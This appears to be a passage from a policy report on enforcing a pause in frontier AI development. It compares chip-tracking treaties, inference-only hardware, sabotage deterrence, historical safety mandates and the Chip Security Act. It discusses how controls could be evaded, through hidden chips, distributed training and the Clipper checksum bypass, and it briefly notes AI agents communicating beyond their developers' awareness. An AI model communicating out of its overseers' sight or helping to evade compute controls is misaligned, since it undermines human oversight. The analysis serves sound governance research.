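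At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations and 18 days to perform 10^22. An unregistered cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the middle rule fairly easily but not the ban. That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same 16 chips could train a model in 67 days that matched one trained with 10^24 operations today.

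The treaty would therefore also ban research into more powerful general AI. MIRI's researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would watch them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and espionage, and would check that approved training runs used no new methods. Scher said in his talk that verifying the research ban looked hard and was one of the plan's weak points.

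Governments would look for the chips by combining sales records, mandatory reporting, power data and surprise inspections. Scher expects this to work for big data centres and is unsure about small ones. If the search found 98.5% of 40 million H100 equivalents, as Plan A assumes for its own search, 600,000 would stay hidden, twice as many as the world's largest AI data centre had in June 2025. A cheat might also leave the chips in thousands of small clusters and use them together to train one model over the internet. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses this problem.

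Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant features for new chips, so that owners could use them more freely with fewer inspections. In this plan, a pause can start without governed chips, which would later make it cheaper and less intrusive.

Scher and his colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. It also cannot prevent a country from leaving openly. The coalition would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with whatever other means its members chose. Because the chips would still exist, a country that left might build a superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Scrapping the chips and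 the factories might extend the time this would take to a decade or more, but the researchers preferred to keep existing AI services available.

### The hardwired pause

An October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposes a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, and governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus.

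The plan starts with production because so few companies are involved. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it depends on one German company for mirrors, as Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in Mint. Scher thinks about three factories make the main component of every advanced AI chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore finds new production much easier to track than chips already sold. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, claims that ASML's machines already have remote off-switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan.

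*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls a production halt "simple". The engineering probably is simple, but Taiwan would have to stop one of its most valuable exports, and if the halt came before the replacement design was ready, the factories would have nothing to switch to.

The replacement chips would also take time to produce. Fithian acknowledges this and says governments would need a plan for existing chips in the meantime. The lead time depends on the kind of chip. Holliday describes one that lacks certain operations needed for training and might run only models that had passed safety tests. A chip that checks for approval is a governed chip, so Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in features is a reasonable guide to its lead time.

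The other kind has a single model's weights built permanently into its circuits. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, already makes one, called the HC1. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes this card, which holds a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 such chips, though a newer manufacturing process would reduce the number. Taalas claims the card answers one user 74 times faster than Nvidia's H200, but nobody had independently tested that figure. The figure also does not show how many H200s each HC1 could replace, because an H200 can serve many users at once.

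Permanent weights are hard to tamper with but also hard to correct. If researchers found a dangerous behaviour in a model a year after its approval, the owner could not simply install a new version. The HC1 has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust how a model behaves. Adapters could fix some faults but could also give the model new abilities, so a treaty would need a rule about them.

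Under the emergency assumptions used for governed chips, a new inference-only chip would also take 37 months to develop and deploy, or 23 if the design were ready to manufacture. A company that already sells a small version might save some development time, and falling demand for training could reduce the number of chips to replace. The hardwired pause would still depend on inspectors and other blunt measures for its first two or three years.

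Fithian is optimistic about that period because frontier training runs are so large. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and it would be hard to disguise what so many chips were doing. He concedes that the verification tools are still in development.

*Is a pause enforceable?* finds that a pause seems enforceable only while a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100 equivalents, or somewhat more if the cheat actively hides. If a run initially needs 100,000 H100 equivalents and developers cut that requirement threefold each year, it would fall to 10,000 in 25 months. Astra's chips are faster than H100s. If each equals 2.5 H100s, the starting point would be 250,000 and the fall would take 35 months. A run ten times larger than Astra's would remain detectable for about two years longer.

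A ten-year pause would require efficiency to improve much more slowly. For an Astra-sized run to stay above 10,000 H100 equivalents for a decade, efficiency could improve by no more than about 26% to 38% a year. Progress may be that slow if training stops and researchers can no longer learn from large experiments. According to the paper, the length of the pause depends on such efficiency gains. Phasing out the old chips would also help. After the exchange, a cheater could get 10,000 only by having hidden one in every 4,000 of the original 40 million.

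Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday list other weaknesses: leaders may lose patience, the census may miss too many old chips, and the makers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists. To reduce the loss to science, they would keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared and open research.

### Coercion and sabotage

All these agreements eventually face the problem of a country that refuses to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals might restrain each other without any agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first covertly, such as through cyberattacks, and if that failed, perhaps by physically attacking data centres.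 If every government expected this, none would start such a project.

The proposal needs no inspectors or trust, which is its main attraction in a crisis. Governments already have the means to spy on and damage each other's infrastructure. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states make their intentions clear in advance, put data centres far from cities and share enough information to prevent an attack based on a false alarm.

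That last condition brings back part of the verification problem, because a state has to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds. Even OpenAI's leaders did not know in early July how much their agents were communicating. If the threshold for an attack is vague, one side may strike over an ordinary training run or fail to react to a dangerous one. Damaging a data centre also does not destroy copies of the model elsewhere.

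The time gained is therefore very uncertain. Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then expanded a secret nuclear programme. An attack on an AI project could similarly delay it by a few months and lead the victim to hide its next one. It could also start a war between nuclear powers. The threat of sabotage might discourage states from openly withdrawing from a treaty, but sabotage is a poor way to fill a gap of several years.

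### How long the measures could hold

The measures a rival can verify most easily tend to be those a country can tolerate for the shortest time. The second table gives the remaining comparisons, which are again mostly rough judgements.

| Measure | What stays unverified | Main cost | How long it might hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company pause | Whether the company has really stopped | A lost lead over competitors | Weeks to a few months |
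| Order to stop training | Whether chips serving customers are also training | Lost progress, and lawsuits | 6–12 months in one country, longer if rivals join |
| Freeze on chip shipments | Smuggling and stockpiles | Lost sales and a shortage of computing | Months to years |
| Cutting power | Hidden sites and private generators | Loss of AI services | Days to weeks |
| Gathering chips | Hidden chips and secret research | Inspections, moving equipment, leaked secrets | Years, if members cooperate |
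| Halting chip production | What the installed base is doing | Idle or converted factories | Years, if Taiwan cooperates |
| Coercion or sabotage | Surviving copies and hidden projects | Risk of war | Unpredictable |

MIRI's researchers believe their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. If they are right, governments would not have to wait for governed chips. The hardwired plan would eventually need new chips, but it could begin with inspectors and a production halt.

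Critics reply that financial pressure would end any such arrangement. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors valued those commitments on the assumption that growth would continue, so they would press for any pause to end. Amodei, whose company has paused more than most, still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

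The company pauses are only weak evidence about economic pressure. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, and six weeks without pretraining did not take any of the company's current products off the market. A year without new models would be a much harder test. Inference-only rules would leave companies something to sell, which is a good reason to think a well-designed pause could outlast a shutdown.

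Mistrust is probably the bigger threat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that a pause can become more fragile even while everyone complies. If the two countries stop training but keep buying chips, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier faster each year. If computing power grew 2.5-fold annually for five years, the length of the pause in Plan A, it would end up 98 times larger. A secret run that needed 100 days on a given share of a country's chips at the start would then need only about one day, leaving each side almost no time to react to cheating. Halting chip production along with training would remove this danger, but it would also delay any governed chips not yet on sale.

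The next table turns these assumptions into bridging times and compares them with the delays of 8, 22 and 51 months for governed chips.

| Assumption | Bridging time | Delays it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops for six weeks and its rivals continue | 0–1.5 months | None |
| The United States stops alone until China catches up | 6–12 months | Perhaps 8 months |
| The United States and China stop, but mistrust ends the pause after a year | 12 months | 8 months |
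| The United States and China stop, and other countries catch up | About 24 months | 8 months, and narrowly 22 |
| All countries stop, but training efficiency triples yearly | 25–35 months | 8 and 22 months |
| The hardwired pause lasts as long as intended | 120 months | All three |

MIRI's researchers gave the lower figure for an American pause and the estimate of a couple of years for a US-China pause. The 12-month figure comes from Amodei's view that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The one-year figure for how long a pause would last before mistrust ended it is hypothetical. Pessimists such as Dodge and Hochberg would put it near zero, because they expect China to cheat from the start.

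Plan A gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, an estimate between those of the optimists and the pessimists. If that risk were spread evenly over the decade, the agreement would have about an 89% chance of holding for 22 months and a 76% chance of holding for 51. These odds assume that both governments had already accepted a very demanding bargain with extensive monitoring, and Plan A considers even that unlikely.

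On these estimates, blunt measures could replace governed chips only if Washington and Beijing cooperated for many years. With one or two years of cooperation, they could only cover the time until governed chips were in place, and whether they lasted long enough would depend mostly on how much work engineers had finished beforehand. A 12-month American pause would cover the eight-month delay but not the longer ones. Even then, China would have to install the governed chips during the pause, and an American pause alone would give it little reason to do so.

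Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks instead that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, far more than the short American lead can provide. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

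There is some support for pausing early. *AI breakout time* argues that each new model helps to build the next, so a pause at a higher level of capability leaves less work to slow down a cheat. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single AI laboratory. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to its measure of accumulated risk during the wait, then reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, when extra computing power lets the laboratory catch up quickly. The benefit shrinks as the laboratory's models become more dangerous to keep running, and a pause that starts after about month 13 increases the total risk.

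That result assumes that developing AI twice as fast makes each month no more than twice as dangerous. If the danger more than doubles, the rush after a pause could cancel the pause's benefit. A government using blunt measures as a stopgap would therefore need a way to lift them gradually, before investors or a frightened rival ended them all at once.

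## Whether safety hardware is mandated in calm times or after disasters

Blunt measures would last long enough only if engineers had done much of the work on governed chips before the crisis. Research mainly needs money, but early deployment would probably need a law, because most buyers have no reason of their own to pay for the features. Legislators could pass such a law in calm times or wait until a disaster forces them to act.

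If safety hardware is mandated in calm times, engineers have time to test their designs and officials have time to hear objections, so the rule should fit the problem. But the companies that would have to pay follow the issue closely while most voters ignore it, and they can often block the law. Another hypothesis is that only a disaster overcomes this resistance, and that the resulting rules are rushed. They may require unfinished equipment or address only the latest accident.

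### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory of why timing matters so much. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes its three separate streams: attention moving from problem to problem, specialists slowly developing solutions, and politics, meaning whether the people in power are willing and able to act. A major change becomes possible when the three come together in a "window of opportunity", but most windows close before anyone uses them.

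Policymakers usually move on before anyone can design a solution, so Kingdon expected successful advocates to have one ready. Specialists would already have revised it through a long "softening" until it looked feasible, affordable and acceptable. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may stay interested in a problem only if they know a solution exists. A tested governed chip would shorten the lead time and, if Cairney and Zahariadis are right, might also keep leaders interested for longer after a crisis.

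Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the disasters themselves. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face meets most of this definition, although the harm was small and the public did not learn at once who was responsible.

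Birkland called disasters "potential" focusing events because many change nothing, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. School shootings get much attention in the United States but rarely lead to new policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Companies may also keep resisting after a disaster. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that some groups try to contain an issue while others try to expand it.

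The two theories make somewhat different predictions about governed chips. Kingdon's account implies that a crisis that arrives before the design is finished will probably pass without a mandate. Birkland's more easily allows for a law passed before the design is finished, with officials learning from the disaster what to require. But DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not proof of learning, since many laws just send more money to existing programmes. Birkland has since called his original theory of how disasters lead to learning "rather mechanistic".

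### Collision warnings in airliners

American airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, times the replies to work out how far away each aircraft is, and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one gets too close.

The airline industry began its first concerted effort to build a collision-avoidance device after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, according to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. By the 1970s companies had several designs, but each could detect only aircraft with a similar device. GAO's *Air Safety* notes that no aircraft had one, so the first buyer would have gained nothing. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose to develop a system that could also detect ordinary transponders, which answer air traffic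 radar and were already on more than 100,000 aircraft. TCAS, announced in 1981, was an improved version of that system.

On 31 August 1986, a small private plane hit an Aeroméxico jet over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people, according to FOX 5 DC's *A look back at a 1986 fatal plane crash*. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners* (1986) reports that 19 days later the head of the FAA abandoned the agency's voluntary approach to collision-alert systems and said the technology was ready. The airlines wanted engineers to remove all the bugs first, because a false warning could cause a collision. On 30 December 1987, 16 months after the crash, a new law gave airlines four years to install the collision-alert system TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats.

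When the law passed, only prototypes of TCAS were ready. Nobody was selling a unit, and the FAA did not expect one on the market until early 1990. The mandate helped to solve this problem. GAO found that the FAA's proposed rule had strengthened companies' interest in a simpler version for small airliners, because it identified the first buyers. This complicates Ansari's advice to delay mandates until the mechanisms exist, since companies may not finish a mechanism that nobody has to buy.

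The deadline was too tight. About half of the 70 comments on the FAA's proposal raised concerns about the schedule, but the law did not let the agency change it. *Implementing TCAS*, the second part of the same congressional study, warned that airlines would put off buying the equipment until late 1991. The share of the fleet with TCAS could then go from under 10% to over 80% within a year, leaving no time to learn from a gradual rollout. Congress later moved the deadline to the end of 1993.

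The rule was well suited to preventing a similar accident. The small plane at Cerritos had a transponder that did not report its altitude, so TCAS could have warned the jet's pilots but not told them whether to climb or descend. For this reason, the law also made the FAA require altitude-reporting transponders on more aircraft. Congress was less successful when it tried to plan ahead. It required TCAS to be upgradable to a future version that would also tell pilots to turn left or right, but engineers eventually abandoned that version.

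An even more hurried rule had worked a decade earlier. In December 1974, after a series of crashes, the FAA gave airlines one year to install devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. *Implementing TCAS* reports that frequent false alarms made pilots distrust the devices at first, and some airlines took until the end of 1976 to comply. But the rate of such crashes fell sharply.

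### Automatic brakes on trains

Positive train control stops a train automatically if the driver is about to cause a collision or go dangerously fast. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (2015), early versions existed in the early 20th century, and regulators had urged railroads to adopt some form of it for decades before Congress required it.

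On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran through a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law 34 days later. It required many passenger and freight lines to install positive train control, which can brake a train automatically, by 31 December 2015.

The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2013) explains that the act defined what the system had to do but not how it should work. That was sensible, because legislators could not have designed it in a month. But American railroads run trains on one another's tracks, so they still had to work out how to make their systems work together. They also had to equip more than 20,000 locomotives and 60,000 miles of track, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railroad Safety and Positive Train Control Extension Act (S. 650)*.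 The U.S. Department of Transportation put the industry's cost at more than $14 billion.

Three months before the deadline, GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reported that most railroads did not expect to meet it. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions. The system was not working on all the required lines until the end of 2020, more than 12 years after Chatsworth. During that wait, in May 2015, a speeding Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia on a curve where the system was not yet in operation, killing eight people.

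This case supports both parts of the crisis hypothesis. Decades of persuasion in calm times had failed, but a law passed within five weeks of one crash. The law required the right function but set a deadline that the industry could not meet.

### Clipper and the wiretap law

In the early 1990s, the US government tried twice in calm times to keep its ability to listen to telephone calls. One attempt failed and the other became law.

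The Clipper chip, which critics still cite against governed chips, was the government's response to AT&T's plan to sell a telephone device that encrypted calls. The White House announced the chip in April 1993, after the hardware was finished, and it became the basis of a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's secret key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt a call.

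With each call, the chip sent a block of data that helped investigators recover the key. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. The check had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer would need less than an hour on average to find a false block that worked. The user would then keep the strong encryption without giving the government access.

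The government had kept the chip's encryption method secret and asked five outside experts to review it. They found no serious weakness in it, but the flaw was in the access feature. A finished device can therefore still be unfit for use if outsiders have not tried to break the whole system. Customers also had little reason to buy a product that gave the government a way in when they could buy or download encryption without one. By 1996 the project had effectively ended.

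The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) became law on 25 October 1994. It requires telephone companies to build networks that allow police to carry out authorised wiretaps. No particular disaster prompted the law. The FBI had been complaining since 1992 that digital switches and mobile phones were making wiretaps harder, and it kept pressing Congress until the companies and legislators reached a compromise.

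Congress made several concessions to the companies. It authorised $500 million to pay for changes to older equipment, let the industry write its own technical standards, barred the police from dictating designs and exempted internet services. Unlike Clipper's potential customers, the telephone companies could not avoid the rule by choosing another product. Chipmakers are in a similar position while only a few of them can make advanced chips, but their foreign customers could choose another product.

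Even with four years to comply, the companies were late. They did not publish their standard until late 1997, and regulators extended the October 1998 deadline for the basic functions to June 2000. The law suited the telephone network of 1994, but much communication soon moved to the internet, and regulators did not extend the rules to broadband until 2005. In 2024 American officials said that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies' networks, and the hackers reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Critics of built-in chip controls fear the same kind of attack.

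### Tools built before an agreement

Two international cases are closer to what advocates of governed chips have in mind, because engineers prepared the tools before governments agreed to use them.

The group of scientists that Daley cites as a model began work in 1976 at an international disarmament conference in Geneva. Its task was to design a worldwide network that could detect underground nuclear tests and distinguish them from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two usually produce different patterns of waves. The scientists ran large international trials of the network in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995.

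The opportunity for a complete ban on nuclear testing came when the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing. Negotiations began in January 1994, and the treaty was ready for signature in September 1996. Scientists had already been working on monitoring for 18 years when the talks began, so their work did not prompt the negotiations. But it gave the negotiators a system to build on, which many countries had helped to test.

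The network works well. It was still incomplete in 2006 when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was much smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. Having the technology ready made the treaty easier to write, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Inspectors therefore still cannot use the treaty to visit the site of a suspected test.

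Preparation for the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons took only months. The Pentagon was worried about the stockpile, and in early 2013 US Army engineers began building a mobile plant to neutralise chemical agents by mixing them with hot water and other chemicals. The United States had already destroyed some of its own weapons this way, so the engineers mainly had to make a known process portable. They had a working machine by the summer.

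On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and on 14 September it agreed with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The UN Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September. No country would accept the most dangerous chemicals, so the United States installed two of the machines for destroying them on a ship, the *Cape Ray*. The crew began work in July 2014 and destroyed about 600 tonnes in six weeks.

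Most of the delay came from getting the chemicals out of a country at war. The machines worked as designed, but they could destroy only what Syria handed over. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Monitoring devices in declared data centres would have the same weakness if a government hid other data centres.

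### What readiness changed

The next table compares how far the technology had come when each window opened with how long the later steps took.

| Case | Technology when the window opened | Window to rule | Rule to service | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner collision warnings | Prototypes, but nothing on sale | 16 months | 6 years for the whole fleet | Good |
| Positive train control | An old idea without a shared system | 5 weeks | 12 years for all required lines | Right function, unrealistic deadline |
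| Clipper chip | Finished, with an undiscovered flaw | 10 months to a voluntary standard | Never in wide use | Poor |
| CALEA | No common standard | About 2 years | Nearly 6 years to the extended deadline | Good for telephones, poor for the internet |
| Nuclear test monitoring | Two international trials completed | 32 months | Network largely working, treaty not in force | Good |
| Syrian chemical weapons | A working machine | 5 weeks | 9 months to the start of destruction | Good for declared stocks |

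In these cases, how ready the equipment was made little difference to how quickly a rule passed. Congress acted fastest on train control, which was much less ready than TCAS. Readiness seems to have mattered more once the equipment had to work. Scale explains part of the difference at that stage, because the Americans needed two machines for Syria's chemicals while the railroads had to equip tens of thousands of locomotives.

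The history of TCAS gives a fairer comparison, because it includes three major collisions in the same industry. The Grand Canyon collision of 1956 killed 128 people, and another over San Diego in 1978 killed 144, but neither led to a mandate for collision warnings. The Cerritos collision of 1986 did, though it killed fewer people (82). By then the FAA had already chosen a design and flown prototypes, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The earlier disasters probably helped too. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that policy windows usually open after experience of a problem accumulates, and seldom after a single event.

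The earlier collisions also produced much of that readiness. The 1956 collision intensified the industry's research, and the 1978 collision made the FAA work harder to finish its system. If AI follows this pattern, the July attack may mainly spur research, and a later incident may bring the mandate. That may be too slow for AI, because 30 years passed between the Grand Canyon and Cerritos collisions, while Amodei worries about something far worse within a year.

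A mandate would not guarantee delivery on time. The original deadlines gave four years for TCAS, four for CALEA and a little over seven for train control. The actual or extended times were 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. If the 66-month lead time for governed chips slipped by the same proportion, it would become 92 to 112 months. That may be too pessimistic, because engineers estimated the 66 months, while legislators set the deadlines. But the four-year deployment estimate does not allow for the problems that delayed the railroads, such as making equipment from different companies work together.

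The best preparation for a crisis would therefore include a finished chip, a common standard, independent attempts to break the whole system, and a small rollout to reveal practical problems. The cases from calm times suggest that governments could do some of this early if they paid part of the cost and asked only a few companies to act. An early rule could also be narrow, as CALEA was, and legislators could extend it after a crisis.

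### Disasters that led to nothing

These six cases are a poor sample. They are well known partly because they led to change, and nobody has counted the comparable disasters that didn't. Aviation gives some idea of how many there may be. GAO counted 329 mid-air collisions in American airspace from 1975 to 1986, with 777 deaths. Most involved only small private aircraft, and 29 involved commercial carriers. Even in aviation, which has active regulators and a long record of learning from accidents, few disasters lead to a mandate.

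A more recent collision shows that a deadly accident and an available technology may not be enough to produce a mandate. On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's collision warning system worked properly but gave no instruction to climb or descend because of built-in altitude limits, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). Investigators calculated that ADS-B In, which receives the positions that most aircraft already broadcast, could have alerted the crew 59 seconds before impact. Their agency had recommended requiring it since 2008.

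The Senate unanimously passed a bill to require it in December 2025. Days before the House vote in February, the Pentagon withdrew its support, citing costs and security risks. The House then voted 264 to 133 for the bill under a fast-track procedure, as AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reported. The procedure required a two-thirds majority, so the bill failed by one vote.

In April the House passed its own version by 396 to 10. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* quotes victims' families who objected that this version relied on technologies that were "not market ready". They predicted that companies would ask for waivers and that Congress would be pressed to delay the deadline, much as it had been with train control. On 17 November House and Senate negotiators agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft in busy airspace.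 In early December, more than 22 months after the crash, they had still not settled the rules for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

An AI rule could face similar opposition, because armed forces use AI chips too. A law that exempted the military might pass sooner, but a rival government would have little reason to trust a pause that left military data centres unmonitored.

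Users in the transport cases also had little reason to defeat the hardware. Pilots want collision warnings to work, and a railroad gains almost nothing by secretly disabling its brakes, so early faults were mostly a nuisance, and engineers could correct them. Clipper is a better precedent for hardware whose owners want to defeat it, and a single researcher found a way around it within about a year of its announcement.

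## The Chip Security Act, 2025 to 2026

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way to check that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not reached China or another restricted country. Congress worked on the act for more than 17 months without a crisis, and then for five weeks during a scandal over Nvidia's export controls, so it is the best current test of whether legislators mandate chip features in calm times or only after a shock. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed reportedly agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

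### Seventeen months without a scandal

Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 with three other Republicans and four Democrats. Sen. Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. Huizenga tried this in August 2025 with an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). President Trump signed that year's defence law on 18 December (Mayer Brown, *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule*, 2026), but the Chip Security Act was still a separate bill afterwards.

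The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB3447*. Its supporters were worried about smuggling, not about AI systems escaping control. Asianet Newsable reported that the bill was a response to a House committee's conclusion that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. Another small shock in the calm period had come that same month, when prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

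The separate bill then stalled, and in late June LegiPlex listed no action since the committee vote. On 28 June Huizenga tried again to add the measure to the defence bill, through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026, *US House passes defense authorization bill*). The Senate never passed its own. A vote to begin debate there failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, with Democrats objecting to military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed.

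### The scandal and the agreement

On 29 October the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a connection with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials had concluded that the Megaspeed executive was passing information to Beijing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry denied it, and Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) notes that nobody has accused Huang or Nvidia of making illegal sales.

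The story mattered for export controls because American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites research linking the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang, who had long lobbied against tighter controls on sales to China, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later.

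Legislators immediately used the scandal to push for chip legislation. By 11 November, the sponsors of three chip bills had called on Congress to include the bills in the final defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Besides the Chip Security Act, these were the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The Senate's version already included all three. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and Hakeem Jeffries, who was likely to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep the provisions.

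On 3 December Sen. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed. Scott gave it shortly before opening a televised hearing where senators questioned Huang about export controls.

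When Eastland wrote, negotiators had not yet released the final defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. The only separate vote on the Chip Security Act was in the House committee. Trump had not endorsed the three bills by mid-November, and he could still veto the package. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

### What the drafts require

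Under Huizenga's June amendment, the Commerce Department could choose from several mechanisms. Auditors could visit the buyer's site, a reliable company could attest that it still controlled all its chips, or a trusted server could work out a chip's location by timing its replies. Audits alone would satisfy the requirement. Rehman points out that the March version calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, and that an owner who knew the schedule could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

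Under the drafts, Commerce would first require basic mechanisms, then assess whether exporters should add stronger ones. All deadlines in the first two rows of the table run from the day the bill becomes law.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, with a report at 210 days and a draft rule at 270 |
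| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years, then annually for three more years |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms | "Shall", within 2 years of the assessment | "May", within 2 years of the assessment | "May", within 2 years of the assessment |
| Latest date for stronger mechanisms | 3 years | 4 years | 4 years after the first assessment cycle, 7 after the last |

The committee version's deadlines add up to four years rather than five, because the one-year deadline for basic mechanisms falls during the assessment. If Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2026 and the final text kept these deadlines, Commerce would have to require basic mechanisms by December 2027. It could require stronger ones as late as December 2030, or December 2033 if they resulted from the last annual assessment in the June amendment.

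The change from "shall" to "may" matters more than the extra year. Under the May 2025 bill, a Secretary of Commerce who judged a stronger mechanism appropriate had to require it within two years. The later versions only allow the Secretary to require it, so the two-year limit is more like an expiry date on that power than a deadline. A Secretary who wanted to avoid a fight with chipmakers could judge a mechanism appropriate and never require it.

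Congress also narrowed the range of possible stronger mechanisms. The May 2025 bill would have required officials to study workload verification, which checks what a chip is computing, and ways to alter how smuggled chips work. A marked-up draft of 15 July 2025, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, struck out both. The same draft lengthened the first deadline from 180 days to one year and included a statement that the act did not direct officials to require kill switches or hardware-based location checks. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. If so, some of that pressure preceded this draft, which came eight months before the chipmakers' trade body published its statement against untested mechanisms.

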